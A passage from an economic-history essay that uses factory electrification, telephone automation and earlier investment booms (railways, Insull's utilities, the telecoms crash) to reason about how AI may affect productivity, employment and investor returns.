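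Individual factories may gain from a new technology sooner than national productivity statistics suggest. *Gains from factory electrification* (2025) reports that North Carolina manufacturers who electrified became more productive than those who did not, so part of the national lag came from slow adoption.

### Computers and the Solow paradox

The economist Robert Solow wrote in 1987, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." US labour productivity grew by 3.4% a year between 1948 and 1973 but by only 1.2% a year between 1979 and 1997, according to *Computers Can Accelerate Productivity Growth* in Issues in Science and Technology. In businesses outside farming, it grew by roughly 3% a year from about 1995 to 2004, and then growth fell by about half. Most economists now attribute the surge to information technology, as Sytsma (2025) notes in a RAND paper,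 *The Dynamics Behind Artificial Intelligence's Impact on Productivity Growth*.

Economists offered three main explanations for the delay: mismeasurement, a small stock of computers, and slow reorganisation.

Statisticians find it hard to measure the output of a hospital or law firm, or the value of a new product that does more than the old one. If they miss an improvement in quality, they overstate inflation and understate growth. But mismeasurement can explain a slowdown only if it got worse. The economist Zvi Griliches suggested that it had, because hard-to-measure services were a growing part of the economy. That shift accounts for at most a tenth of the slowdown after the 1960s. David argued that computers had also made it cheaper to launch new products, and that official statistics tend to miss the early falls in these products' prices. He put the effect at 0.3–0.5 percentage points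 a year between 1977 and 1992, which is substantial but well short of the whole slowdown.

Stephen Oliner and Daniel Sichel argued in 1994 that there were too few computers to make much difference to growth. Computing equipment was then only about 2% of the business capital stock. In standard growth accounting, if computers earn 1% of national income and their stock grows by 20% a year, they add only 0.2 percentage points to annual growth. This explanation predicts that growth will rise as the stock builds up, as it did in the late 1990s, and it doesn't require unmeasured gains or slow reorganisation.

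David's explanation was that firms had to reorganise around computers, as factories had around motors. The surge fits this explanation, but much of the surge came from the industries that made the technology. Oliner and Sichel later estimated that TFP grew by 1.2% a year between 1996 and 1999, with only 0.5 points coming from outside computer and chip production. The rest came from the equipment getting better and cheaper. The equivalent for AI would be builders producing far more computing per dollar while most adopters had yet to change how they worked.

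### Investment that national accounts miss

Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson combined mismeasurement and reorganisation in a theory they call the productivity J-curve. Sytsma explains that national accounts record $100 million spent on a factory as investment, but treat much of the same amount spent on an AI model, new procedures and retraining as an ordinary operating cost. Measured productivity can therefore fall at first and rise later, in the shape of a J.

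Suppose a firm has 100 employees who produce $10 million of goods a year. For two years, ten of them stop their usual work to redesign the business around AI. Output falls to $9 million a year, but the firm also creates $1 million a year of procedures and knowledge that the accounts leave out. In the third year, all 100 return to ordinary work, and the new procedures raise output to $10.3 million.

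| Year | Employees | Measured output | Unmeasured investment | Measured output per employee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 100 | $10.0 million | none | $100,000 |
| 1 | 100 | $9.0 million | $1.0 million | $90,000 |
| 2 | 100 | $9.0 million | $1.0 million | $90,000 |
| 3 | 100 | $10.3 million | none | $103,000 |

Measured productivity falls by 10% and then jumps by 14%. The fall is an illusion, because the ten employees were still producing something valuable, and so is most of the jump. The firm invested $2 million and now earns an extra $0.3 million a year, or 15%, which could be no more than an ordinary return after allowing for the new procedures going out of date.

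Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson estimated that counting the unmeasured investment that accompanied spending on computer hardware and software would have put US total factor productivity almost 16% above the official figure at the end of 2017. The result depends on how much unmeasured investment they assumed went with each dollar of measured spending, which they inferred from companies' stock-market values. If investors were too optimistic about technology companies, the estimate is too high.

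In the example, reported profits fall by $1 million a year during the redesign, but nobody loses a job. Reorganisation takes a lot of labour, so the J-curve can explain disappointing early profits without any displacement.

### Routine jobs and recessions

The computer era eliminated jobs, especially routine ones such as bookkeeping, filing and assembly work, where people follow set procedures. Routine occupations made up more than half of US employment in the early 1980s and less than half thirty years later. Their share declined gradually over the period but very unevenly from year to year.

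Nir Jaimovich and Henry Siu, in *Job Polarization and Jobless Recoveries*, found that the great majority of routine jobs lost since the mid-1980s disappeared during recessions or within a year of them. Employment in these occupations had recovered after earlier recessions, but not after those of 1990–91, 2001 and 2007–09. Jaimovich and Siu calculate that this lack of recovery in routine jobs accounts for the slow recovery of total employment. A plausible reason is that a firm loses less by reorganising when sales are already weak, and can then leave the old jobs unfilled when customers return.

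Christopher Foote and Richard Ryan replied in *Labor-Market Polarization over the Business Cycle* that middle-skill jobs had always been more sensitive to recessions, partly because many are in volatile industries such as construction and manufacturing. This explains why the jobs disappear in recessions better than why they stopped coming back. Georg Graetz and Guy Michaels raised a more serious problem in *Is Modern Technology Responsible for Jobless Recoveries?*, which compared 71 recessions in 17 developed countries between 1970 and 2011. Outside the United States, middle-skill employment did not recover more slowly after the later recessions, even in industries with many routine tasks, although those countries were using the same technology.

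The American pattern is therefore well documented, but computers may not be its main cause. If recessions do bring forward job losses from automation, AI could appear to have no effect on employment for a long time and then cause sudden job losses in a recession.

### Whether a lag delays job losses too

A firm that has to reorganise before a new technology makes it more productive should usually also have to reorganise before the technology replaces many of its workers. The factory figures fit this. Between 1899 and 1919, as electric motors came to supply more than half of factory power, hours worked rose by 74% and output per unit of capital fell by 30%. Over the next decade, output rose by 64% while hours fell by 5%, and output per unit of capital rose by 52%. At 1919 output per hour, factories would have needed 72% more hours than they used to produce the output of 1929.

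Factory employment grew while capital was becoming less productive, and the big savings in labour came when capital was becoming more productive. This is the opposite of rapid job losses with poor returns on investment. The phrase "technological unemployment" also came into common use in the second half of the 1920s. The economist Harry Jerome began a study of how labour shortages encouraged mechanisation, but by the time he finished, it was about how mechanisation caused unemployment.

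The comparison has limits. Profit rates depend on wages and prices as well as output per unit of capital. More expensive labour and better management contributed to the fall in hours. The figures cover only manufacturing, so they do not show where displaced workers went. They do show that productivity can lag for a long time without a fall in factory work.

Arithmetic also links job losses to labour productivity. Suppose 100 people produce $10 million of output, and AI replaces ten of them without reducing output. Output per employed person immediately rises by 11%. If the ten find new jobs in which they produce half as much as before, the 100 people produce $10.5 million, and productivity still rises by 5%. Large job losses could leave labour productivity unchanged only if output fell, or if displaced workers moved into jobs where they produced almost nothing. So-so automation, however,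 can raise labour productivity while hardly changing TFP.

A lag therefore supports a forecast of fast job losses with poor returns only if firms can cut jobs before they have done the reorganisation that makes AI profitable. AI may be able to answer customers' emails or process invoices with few other changes to the business, saving a little on each task, while larger gains require a redesign. An electric motor could not take over a clerk's or machinist's tasks in this way, so AI may differ from electricity in this respect. Managers may also cut staff because they expect savings that have not yet arrived, or to pay for the AI itself. Or a recession may force them to cut staff before they have reorganised.

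The recession could begin with investors' losses. The US recession of 2001 followed heavy losses on internet and telecoms shares, and routine jobs disappeared during it and did not return. If losses on AI investments caused a similar downturn, poor returns would precede the displacement and help cause it. This sequence is possible, but one recession with several causes is weak evidence for it.

Competition can also reduce returns while jobs disappear, as in the insurer example, but this can happen without a lag and can continue long after every firm has reorganised.

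Builders of AI infrastructure are more exposed to a lag than adopters, because they pay for chips and data centres before most customers have reorganised. If customers take eight years to reorganise and the chips are out of date after five, the first owners may never recover their money. Job losses would be slow in those years and might speed up later, when customers use equipment that other investors paid for. In that case, the first owners' poor returns would come several years before the heavy job losses.

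The lag might be shorter for AI than it was for electricity. Japan adopted factory electrification from abroad, and by 1930 its transition was more complete than America's, partly because many small workshops went straight from hand tools to electric motors. AI often needs no new buildings. But David warned in 1990 that a firm's records and procedures do not wear out as factories do, so nothing forces the firm to replace them. A shorter lag would bring forward both the job losses and the profits that depend on reorganisation.

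### Recent US productivity

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in November 2026 that labour productivity in businesses outside farming was 2.1% higher in the third quarter than a year earlier. That growth rate was at the low end of its range over the previous two years. It was faster than in most of the 1980s but slower than in the computer surge of 1995–2004, and far below the 5% a year that American factories achieved in the 1920s.

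Labour productivity can rise because workers become more skilled, because they have more capital to work with (capital deepening), or because total factor productivity (TFP) rises. Sytsma's breakdown, published in December 2025, suggests that capital deepening has added about 0.9 percentage points a year to productivity growth since 2023, up from about 0.3 in 2010–19, and that workers' skills have added about 0.4, up from about 0.2. TFP growth improved only modestly. Sytsma compares these changes with the early computer era, when heavy spending on equipment came before TFP growth, but does not claim that AI caused them.

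The same pattern could come from building too much. An idle data centre adds to the capital stock but not to output, so in the accounts it raises the contribution of capital and lowers TFP by the same amount. One would therefore expect strong capital deepening with modest TFP growth both in the early years of a J-curve and during a wasteful investment boom.

In *Generative AI at the Crossroads*, Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2025) divide inventions into three kinds. Inventions like the light bulb raise productivity growth only while people are adopting them. Those like the dynamo keep growth higher for longer by leading to further inventions, and those like the microscope do so by making research more efficient. They find that generative AI has features of both the dynamo and the microscope. They expect it to raise productivity, but caution that firms have historically taken a long time to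 absorb such technologies. They wrote this a year before the latest figures, and one year of 2.1% growth gives them little reason to change their view.

A single year's productivity figure would also be weak evidence about displacement. In the middle scenario of Korinek and colleagues, TFP rises by only about 0.8 percentage points a year by 2030. An effect that small would be hard to distinguish from business-cycle fluctuations, even with cognitive employment falling by 3.9%.

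## Factory, city and company records from electrification and telephone automation

National productivity figures average together factories that had cheap electricity and factories that had none. Records from individual factories and cities separate the two groups, and they show that some places changed much faster than the country as a whole.

### Factories near cheap hydropower

*Powering Up Productivity* (Fiszbein, Lafortune and colleagues, 2020) uses US manufacturing censuses from 1890 to 1940, broken down by industry and county. The data cover 142 industries in 134 mostly large urban areas, which made up between a third and half of American manufacturing for most of the period.

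They could not just compare factories that used electricity with factories that did not, because the best-run factories may have electrified first. So they relied on an industry's earlier power use and a factory's distance from hydroelectric plants, which had little to do with how well the factory was run. Some industries, such as flour milling and ice making, already used a lot of power for each dollar of output in 1890 and stood to gain most from cheap electricity. Electricity was cheapest near hydroelectric plants because utilities could not yet transmit it far at a reasonable cost. As late as 1947, manufacturers more than 70 km from one of the early plants paid about a cent more per kilowatt-hour, a difference of roughly half the average price.

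Suppose, using invented figures, that output per worker grew between 1890 and 1920 by 30% in flour mills and 15% in clothing workshops near hydropower, and by 20% and 16% elsewhere. Growth in the mills exceeded growth in the workshops by 15 percentage points near hydropower and 4 points elsewhere, so the method attributes the 11-point difference to cheap electricity. This comparison cancels out anything that helped every industry in a county, such as a good harbour, or one industry in every county, such as a better milling machine.

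Being near hydropower raised output per worker more in industries that used more power. Between an industry at the 75th percentile of power use and one at the 25th, the difference was 4% by 1900 and about 11% by 1920, where it stayed until 1940.

When Fiszbein and colleagues compared power-hungry industries with others across all counties together, the gain did not appear until 1930. The same data therefore contain both David's long lag and a fast local gain. Fiszbein and colleagues conclude that the main obstacle was the price or unavailability of electricity, not the need to reorganise. Factories near hydropower did reorganise, but within about ten years. These factories used more capital per worker and a wider variety of occupations, with relatively fewer craftsmen and more low-skilled production workers. Workers' share of income also seems to have fallen, though the estimate is statistically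 clear only for 1920.

The 1900 result is the least secure. The average industry then had only about 0.07 electric horsepower per worker, against 0.5 in 1910, so a 4% gain is surprisingly large. The map of hydroelectric plants also dates from 1912. When Fiszbein and colleagues instead used a list of 44 stations that existed in 1900, the estimates became much noisier and showed a gain only by 1920. Their findings are supported by the fact that power-intensive industries in these counties were not already ahead in 1880. A local gain by 1920 is well supported, and that is still about a decade earlier than the gain in the comparison without location.

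### Before and after in North Carolina

Will Damron's *Gains from factory electrification* follows 714 North Carolina cotton mills through state reports from 1905 to 1926. The share of mills using electricity rose from 5% to 83% over that period. Damron compares each mill's results before and after it electrified with those of mills that had not changed their source of power. This controls for lasting differences between mills, such as a better site, but not for other changes that happened at the same time as electrification, such as the arrival of a new manager.

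Electrification raised the value of a mill's output by about 13%, output per worker by 10% and total factor productivity by 9%, with no detectable change in the number of workers. The best-paid men earned about 4.5% more and the best-paid women about 3% more, while the lowest wages did not change. Damron thinks the new layouts reduced the need for unskilled labour because workers no longer had to carry materials between machines.

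For factories outside the textile industry, the state recorded total wage bills. Among about 1,140 of these that Damron could trace from 1915 to 1920, electrification raised output per worker by about 25% and average pay by about 17%. Across the whole sample, wages as a share of output value were about 4 percentage points lower in electrified factories. Among the traced factories, the share fell by less than 2 points, which could be due to chance, so part of the 4-point gap may reflect other differences between the factories that electrified and those that didn't.

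Mills that ran entirely on electricity produced about 11% more per worker than mills without it. Mills that combined electricity with steam or water power produced only about 1% more, a difference statistically indistinguishable from zero. Because this compares different mills, it is weaker evidence than the before-and-after results, but it supports David's view that owners gained little by adding motors to an old layout. It is also compatible with Fiszbein and colleagues' results if reorganisation was necessary but did not take long once power was cheap.

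Several things kept owners from electrifying, including distance from a hydroelectric plant, existing water power and lack of money. Factories within 30 km of a hydroelectric plant were more likely to use electricity than those more than 70 km away. Mills with water power, which cost little to run once built, switched more slowly than mills with steam engines. In 1915, corporations were 26 percentage points more likely to use electricity than factories with a single owner, but only 3 points more likely after allowing for industry and the amount of capital invested. Even among the 136 mills that opened after 1919, 19 started without electricity. Three of these had bought an old factory, and five were in towns where no other mill had electrified. A mill's earlier productivity had no visible effect on when it switched.

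### Where electricity created jobs and where it cut them

Fiszbein and colleagues found that electricity increased factory employment on average, but the effect differed between markets. Where firms had been small in 1890, output and employment both grew strongly, and output per worker did not clearly rise until 1940. Where firms had been large, output per worker rose at once, output grew less, and employment stayed level or fell.

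They explain this by the way firms set prices. A small firm with many rivals has to pass on savings in energy costs, so it sells more and hires more. A large firm whose customers are less sensitive to price can keep much of the savings as a wider profit margin, so it has little reason to expand. The explanation is plausible, but the censuses did not record how many units factories sold, which is needed to measure margins directly. The missing data also affects the productivity result, because output per worker is measured in dollars. A firm that widens its margin therefore appears more productive even if each worker makes as much as before.

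Morin, in *The Labor Market Consequences of Technology Adoption*, studied an industry where electricity clearly cut jobs. He digitised census returns for American makers of concrete products and matched 630 plants that reported in both 1929 and 1935. The average plant had about 13 workers, many of them labourers, and the main new machine was the powered mixer. One 1929 advertisement promised to turn six men's work into "one man's job".

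To isolate the effect of cheaper electricity, Morin needed an instrument, something that changed its price without otherwise affecting concrete makers. He used the share of each state's electricity that came from coal in 1927. Hydroelectric plants already captured about 90% of the energy in falling water, while coal plants captured only about 25% of the energy in their fuel. As engineers improved coal plants' boilers and steam circuits, electricity prices fell faster in states that depended on coal. Concrete makers locate near their customers rather than where power is cheap, because concrete is heavy and can harden in transit.

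Where electricity prices fell further, plants installed more electric motor power per worker, produced more tons per worker and charged less for concrete. They did not sell detectably more, and they employed fewer people. Morin states in his introduction that cheaper electricity explains 15% of the fall in employment. In his detailed results, a price fall larger by one standard deviation (a typical difference between plants' states) reduced employment by about 0.15 standard deviations. That figure measures differences between plants rather than a share of all the jobs lost, so the 15% is best taken as a rough sign that electricity was a real but secondary cause of job losses during the Depression.

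Morin also divided the plants by how badly the Depression had hit their county, measured by the fall in the value of farm crops. In the harder-hit half, cheaper electricity clearly reduced employment and raised output per worker. In the other half, the only clear effect was more motor power per worker, but the estimates are too uncertain to rule out job losses. The pattern resembles a later one, in which routine jobs disappeared mainly during recessions. Morin suggests that employers used the slump to replace workers with machines, and he treats his average result as an upper limit on the effect in normal times.

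Fiszbein and colleagues suggest that Morin found job losses because a few large firms dominated the industry. But they refer to cement, and Morin studied concrete, which is made from cement in a separate and much more scattered industry. He describes concrete as competitive, noting that fewer than 5% of plants were in a state with fewer than five competitors. Concrete has to be delivered within hours, so some plants may have had more local market power than this statewide count suggests. Still, concrete prices fell along with electricity prices, which is hard to explain if plants were keeping the savings. A simpler explanation for the job losses is that builders, like the shoppers in Tawil's checkout example, did not want much more at a lower price, especially in a slump.

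Job losses in one industry can also coincide with growth in others. *Does Electricity Drive Structural Transformation?* (Gaggl, Gray and colleagues, 2019) measured the spread of high-voltage power lines across US counties between 1910 and 1940, using natural hydropower potential as an instrument. The average expansion raised the share of a county's workers who were operatives, mostly machine operators, by 3.3 percentage points and lowered the share who were farmers by 2.1 points. Electrification accounted for about half of the national increase in operatives, 18% of the fall in farmers and 28% of the rise in manufacturing's share of employment.

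These changes in the mix of jobs could mean that displaced farmers found factory work, or that farmers' children took it while their parents stayed on the farm or stopped working. To find out what happened to particular workers, researchers have to follow them by name.

### Why the telephone company took so long

AT&T replaced most of its local telephone operators with machines, and its records cover the company's decisions and the workers who lost their jobs. Mechanical call switching dates from 1889. AT&T installed its first dial telephones in Norfolk, Virginia, in 1919, and replaced its last local operators, on Santa Catalina Island in California, in 1978. *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2021) investigates why the change took so long.

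Operators connected calls by plugging wires into a switchboard. An exchange with 1,000 subscribers has about 500,000 possible pairs of callers, and one with 10,000 has about 50 million, so large networks became very difficult to run by hand. By the 1920s AT&T was the largest employer in the United States, and operators made up about half of its staff. The company wanted to automate switching mainly to slow the rise in its costs as the network grew.

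AT&T had plenty of capital, skilled managers and long experience with the technology, and it made its own equipment, so several common explanations for slow adoption do not fit it. Feigenbaum and Gross argue that the task itself was simple but that almost everything else in the business depended on it, including prices, billing, equipment and customer service. AT&T had to adapt both the machines and the company before the two worked well together. Even later, each exchange usually needed two or three years of preparation for a final switch that took a few minutes. During that time, the local company sought regulators' approval, distributed dial telephones and drew up new numbers and directories.

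These problems help explain the delay before 1919. The slow spread of dial service over the next six decades had more to do with market size. A small rural exchange had few possible connections, so its operators coped well and a machine saved little. Smaller places got dial service only as the equipment improved or the towns grew. The Depression and wartime copper shortages also slowed installation, but too briefly to explain six decades of slow adoption.

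Feigenbaum and Gross contrast call switching with tasks that a machine can take over without much change elsewhere, such as detecting fraudulent payments. If AI follows the same pattern, the first job losses should come from self-contained tasks.

### What happened to the operators

In cities of up to 100,000 people, AT&T's local companies usually converted every telephone to dial service at once. Feigenbaum and Gross (2024), in *Answering the Call of Automation*, dated these conversions from company archives and local newspapers. They compared employment before and after in 2,846 such cities, 261 of which had switched by 1940. The timing was partly accidental. Lawrence, Massachusetts, switched in 1924, while Lowell, a similar mill town ten miles away, kept its operators until 1939.

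After a city automated its telephone service, the number of women aged 16–25 working as operators fell immediately by 50–80%. The study concentrates on white, American-born women, who held nearly all of these jobs. Companies still needed some operators for long-distance and emergency calls, but they preferred older and more experienced women.

Women usually changed their surnames when they married, so researchers could rarely trace them from one census to the next. Feigenbaum and Gross used family trees from a genealogy website to follow more than 27,000 telephone operators over ten years and compared them with working women of similar age and background from the same neighbourhoods.

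Operators whose city had switched were about 8 percentage points less likely to still be operators ten years later, a drop of roughly a third. Those who had been over 25 were about 7 points less likely to have any job. Women who were still working were about 10 points more likely to have moved to a lower-paid occupation. Many operators left within a few years anyway, often when they married; otherwise these differences would be larger.

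A 1933 US Women's Bureau report gives some idea of what happened to telephone operators in the first year after they were displaced. Of 78 displaced operators in two cities, 18 were working for the telephone company again a year later, 33 had found work in other industries, and 27 were in neither group. Many of the women had been unemployed for a time, and many were earning less.

Young women who entered the labour market after a switch did much better. They lost operator jobs equal to about 1.5% of the group's employment, but the share of young women in work did not detectably change. Waitressing gained about 0.8 points of their employment, typing and secretarial work about 0.5, and beauty work about 0.1, and these gains together nearly equalled the loss. Their occupations paid about 1% less on average. The result for total employment is not firm, because Feigenbaum and Gross can rule out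 a fall as large as the loss of operator jobs with slightly less than 90% confidence.

They favor reinstatement as the explanation. Most of the growth in secretarial work came in local industries that had not employed secretaries before, which suggests that employers found new work for young women who would otherwise have become operators. The recovery was weaker in manufacturing cities and during the Depression. The share of lost income that workers recovered, a parameter in Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's model, was probably close to one for new entrants and clearly lower for older operators.

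### Slow across the country, sudden in each city

The table combines AT&T's figures on the spread of dial service with census counts of operators in the telephone industry. The last column is calculated from the census percentages.

| Year | Bell telephones on dial | All operators | Young, white, American-born women operators |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1920 | very few | 135,000 | 92,000 |
| 1930 | 32% | 182,000 | 108,000 |
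| 1940 | 60% | 153,000 | 42,000 |

AT&T converted almost a third of its telephones to dial during the 1920s, while the number of operators in the country rose by 35%. The share of telephones on dial grew by only about 3 percentage points a year. If each conversion eliminated 65% of the operator jobs involved, dial service eliminated about 2% of the country's operator jobs a year, and the growth of the telephone network more than offset this loss. Telephone operation was still a growing occupation nationally in 1930, though the cities that had already switched had lost most of their young operators' jobs. Operator employment fell in the 1930s because of both the Depression and further conversions.

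Electricity also affected some places long before others, though its early effect was mainly on productivity. In both cases, the national figures lagged partly because the technology took time to reach more places. Steady national employment in an occupation is therefore weaker evidence against fast displacement by AI. The national total can hold steady while some employers cut most of the people who do that work, as long as other employers have not yet adopted the technology or demand is still growing.

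If access is the main obstacle to adoption, as Fiszbein and colleagues argue it was for electricity, AI should spread much faster than electricity did, because a developer can sell the same model to offices everywhere at once. If the main obstacle is fitting the technology into each business, as it was at first for AT&T, adoption could still take many years.

### What the records reveal about profit

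These records contain plenty of data on output, wages and jobs, but they seldom show owners' profit on the capthey invested in the new equipment. Morin's study is a partial exception. He calculated each concrete plant's profit as revenue minus wages, materials and energy, and found no detectable effect from cheaper electricity. His central estimate is a slight fall in profits where electricity became cheaper, but the uncertainty is wide enough to include a rise. Profits at these plants were also falling by about 9% a year during the Depression, which would hide a modest gain.

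His measure does not subtract the cost of new machinery or divide profit by the capital invested. Suppose a plant with $100,000 of capital makes $24,000 a year, about the average profit in 1929. If it spends another $20,000 on electric mixers and its profit stays the same, its return falls from 24% to 20%, even though it needs fewer workers. Morin's plants cut jobs and charged less for concrete, with no visible gain in profit. Of the cases in these records, this one comes closest to combining job losses with poor returns for adopters, but it covers only one industry in an exceptional slump.

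Other factories may have earned better returns. Damron found no detectable change in the capital cotton mills used per dollar of output. If wages also took a smaller share of output, as seems to have happened in other North Carolina industries, owners would probably have earned more on each dollar of capital. But the two findings come from different factories, and neither accounts for the cost of electricity. The large firms in Fiszbein and colleagues' data may have had higher profits with little or no job growth, which would be closer to displacement with good returns.

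AT&T's profits don't reliably show how much it earned from its switching machines, because regulators set telephone rates to limit the company's return on capital. Feigenbaum and Gross argue that regulation still encouraged AT&T to buy equipment, since the company could use the expense to justify higher rates. As a regulated monopoly, AT&T could replace thousands of operators without risking that competitors would drive down its prices.

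AT&T made its own equipment, so it was both builder and adopter. The factories were only adopters, and their accounts do not show what investors earned from the electricity companies that supplied them.

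## What investors earned in earlier technology booms

Stock-exchange records, unlike factory accounts, show what investors in electricity companies earned. Similar records cover railways and telecoms, whose investors also paid for expensive equipment before knowing how many customers would use it.

### The British electrical boom of 1882

In 1882, 39 electrical ventures raised £2.2 million in cash from the British public, according to Kennedy and Delargy's *The False Start* (2025). Thomas Edison had raised only about £370,000 by the end of 1885. Almost half of the British money went to Anglo-American Brush, which owned the rights outside North America to an American street-lighting system, and to 16 companies that had bought regional rights from it.

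In August 1882, Brush's directors paid out the cash from these regional companies as a 100% dividend and awarded themselves bonuses. In December they revealed bank loans and asked shareholders for more money. Outside investors had paid only part of the price of their shares, and the law obliged them to pay the rest on demand. The founders owed nothing because they had issued themselves fully paid shares. By early 1884, shares on which outsiders had paid £8 were trading at £1. All but one of the regional companies had gone into liquidation by the end of 1885, and their shareholders had recovered less than 10% of their cash.

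Most equipment makers did badly too. The Maxim-Weston Electric Company raised about £132,000 and paid back £23,000. Woodhouse and Rawson, which made lamps and switchboards, raised about half a million pounds by 1892 and collapsed the next year. Its bondholders got back 12% of what it owed them, and its shareholders got nothing. Ediswan, which merged the British businesses of Edison and Joseph Swan, was an exception and earned good profits on light bulbs until its patents ran out.

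Companies that sold electricity did much better. Local authorities bought out 17 of them before the First World War, and Kennedy and Delargy calculate that their shareholders had earned an average of 11.1% a year, when British government bonds paid about 3%. Sheffield's company earned 19.6% and Brighton's 2.7%. The average leaves out companies that failed before any council sought to buy them. It also counts three companies as earning 0%, although their shareholders lost their entire investment, according to Kennedy and Delargy (2020) in *Shorting the Future*. Those three had raised only about 5% of the money, so the error is small.

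At least 12 of the 17 companies dated from 1889 or later, so most of these good returns went to people who had invested after the crash. In December 1882, *The Economist* had predicted that electricity would eventually be profitable, but not for that year's over-eager investors.

Money was scarce for years after the crash. Electrical companies raised between £91,000 and £192,000 a year from 1883 to 1886, or 4–9% of what they had raised in 1882. The amount rose to £635,000 in 1887 and £745,000 in 1888.

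Many historians blame this shortage on the Electric Lighting Act of 1882, which let local authorities buy a supply company after 21 years for the second-hand value of its equipment. Kennedy and Delargy reply that determined firms avoided the Act, as in Liverpool, where a company ran its cables over the roofs instead of under the streets. In their earlier paper, they used share prices to show that regulation had almost no effect on the boom and crash of 1882. But money returned to supply companies just as Parliament was preparing to relax the Act, so the law probably held some of them back. The crash better explains the weakness of equipment makers, which the Act affected only indirectly.

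British manufacturers fell behind American and German ones in these years, and British electricity remained expensive and mostly limited to lighting. It displaced few workers in the 1880s. Even the gas companies, its main competitors, tripled their customers between 1890 and 1914. Investors therefore lost money while electricity was displacing workers slowly, and their losses probably contributed to the slow pace by delaying the cheap power that factories would later use.

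### Insull and the American holding companies

Samuel Insull, once Edison's private secretary, built an electricity business around Chicago that served 1.8 million households and businesses by the 1920s, according to American Heritage's *The Fall of Samuel Insull* (2025). Demand was growing quickly, with American electricity use rising from 6 billion kilowatt-hours in 1902 to 118 billion in 1929. Power companies were often local monopolies, and their regulators let them charge enough to cover their costs and make a profit.

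Insull controlled his power companies through holding companies, which exist to own shares in other companies. A holding company could itself belong to another, and most borrowed heavily. This let Insull control a great deal of equipment with little money of his own, but it also magnified any fall in earnings.

Suppose a power company has $100 million of equipment that earns $7 million a year. It has borrowed $60 million at 6% and raised the other $40 million from shareholders. A holding company buys all of the power company's shares, again borrowing 60% of the price at 6%, and a second holding company buys the first in the same way. The table shows how much is left for each company's shareholders after interest, with the percentage return on their money in brackets.

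| Company | Borrowed | From shareholders | Normal year | Earnings down 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power company | $60m | $40m | $3.4m (8.5%) | $2.0m (5.0%) |
| First holding company | $24m | $16m | $1.96m (12.3%) | $0.56m (3.5%) |
| Second holding company | $9.6m | $6.4m | $1.38m (21.6%) | nothing |

After the fall, the power stations still earn $5.6 million, and the power company can pay its lenders in full. The second holding company can't quite cover its interest, and its shares may be worthless.

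Many investors had also paid far too much. Shares in Insull Utility Investments, one of Samuel Insull's holding companies, rose from $30 to $147 in the first eight months of 1929. Someone who bought at the top paid almost five times as much as a buyer in January for a claim on much the same power stations. The main holding companies went into receivership in April 1932, with expected losses of nearly $800 million. Insull had sold many of his companies' shares and bonds to their employees and customers.

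The power stations kept running. Commonwealth Edison, Insull's operating company in Chicago, avoided bankruptcy and still supplies the city. American electricity output fell by about 15% between 1929 and 1932 and returned to its 1929 level by about 1935.

That year Congress passed the Public Utility Holding Company Act, which required holding companies to register with the Securities and Exchange Commission, the federal regulator of financial markets. The Act limited most of them to a single connected group of power companies and banned more than two layers of holding companies above an operating company. Over the following years, holding companies sold many of their power companies or handed the shares to their own shareholders. Congress repealed the Act in 2005.

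Factories had made their big savings in labour during the 1920s, when utility shareholders were still doing well. Far more people lost their jobs after 1929, mainly because of the Depression. Cheaper electricity also contributed to job losses in some industries, as Morin found for concrete makers, but this was unrelated to how Insull had financed his companies.

### Two British railway manias

Britain had a railway boom in the mid-1830s and a larger one in the 1840s. Investors in the earlier boom went through several bad years before it paid off. After a financial panic in 1837, the economy was depressed until 1843, and many lines cost far more to build than planned. *Collective hallucinations and inefficient markets* (Odlyzko, 2010) gives a made-up but typical example. Shareholders have paid £18 towards a £20 share that trades at £9. They pay the last £2, and the share is then worth £10.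 By 1845 the railway is paying decent dividends and the share trades at £40. A shareholder who sold at £10 lost half of what they had paid, and the buyer made four times their money in four years.

By the end of the depression, companies had completed about 2,000 of the 2,200 miles of railway that Parliament had authorised. Odlyzko thinks this boom was unique among large manias because people decided a few years later that it had collapsed too soon. Most of the period's other popular investments, such as new banks and loans to American states, ended badly.

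This success encouraged the mania of the 1840s. Spending on railways peaked in 1847 at £44 million, about 7% of national output and nearly as much as the national government's budget. An index of railway share prices fell 64% between July 1845 and October 1849.

The official forecasts for the new lines put annual profits at about 7% of the money invested, less than the 10% many investors hoped for. Construction ended up costing about 50% more than planned, running costs took 50% of revenue instead of 40%, and revenue was 30–40% below forecast. Suppose a line was expected to cost £1 million and earn £70,000 a year on revenue of about £117,000. If it instead cost £1.5 million and took in £76,000 a year, half of which went on running costs, it would earn £38,000. That is a return of 2.5%, less than the 3% or so that government bonds paid.

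The figures for the whole industry are similar. If half of revenue went on running costs, British railways earned about 2.8% in 1852 and 3.8% in 1860 on all the capital invested in them. Those returns were poor, but not a total loss. Ordinary shareholders bore most of the losses because railway companies had to pay their lenders and preference shareholders (who receive a fixed dividend) first. Established railways had also bought or leased other lines on generous terms. Lenders, preference shareholders and the owners of the acquired lines did very well in almost all cases. In 1849, the novelist Charlotte Brontë owned ordinary shares worth £20 that had originally cost £50 and had once reached £120.

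Odlyzko argues that investors could have foreseen the losses with simple arithmetic. Railway revenue was about £6 million in 1845. The new lines needed it to grow to about £60 million, over a tenth of national output, within roughly six years, but it was only £15 million in 1852. Few people did the calculation, partly because the sceptics of the 1830s had been wrong. Odlyzko may underrate how hard the calculation was at the time, since nobody had reliable figures for national output, though he replies that past railway traffic was enough to show the problem.

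Railways kept spreading throughout. The network grew from 2,441 miles in 1845 to 10,433 in 1860 and about 24,000 in the early 1920s.

Railways displaced stage-coaches on the main routes. Coaches ran 48 million miles in 1836, 37 million in 1844 and 30 million in 1849. Mileage fell by 23% while the first boom's railways were being built and becoming profitable, and by another 19% while shareholders in the second boom were losing money. Coach mileage is only a rough guide to jobs, and many coaches moved to shorter routes that took passengers to stations. The number of horses used in transport did not fall, because people and goods still had to get to the railway. Building the railways also created a great deal of work.

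### The telecoms and dot-com crash

The Nasdaq Composite, an American share index with many technology companies, fell by 78% between March 2000 and October 2002. Many internet companies had spent little on lasting equipment, so they left little behind when they failed. Telecoms companies had spent far more. Odlyzko estimates that new long-distance fibre-optic networks in the United States cost roughly $100 billion, and that European licences for third-generation (3G) mobile phones cost a similar amount. The licence fees went to governments for the use of radio frequencies and did not pay for any networks.

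Many fibre companies had planned for internet traffic to double every few months, when it was roughly doubling every year. Better equipment at the ends of the cables also let each fibre carry much more data. Most of the new fibre was therefore still unused in 2002.

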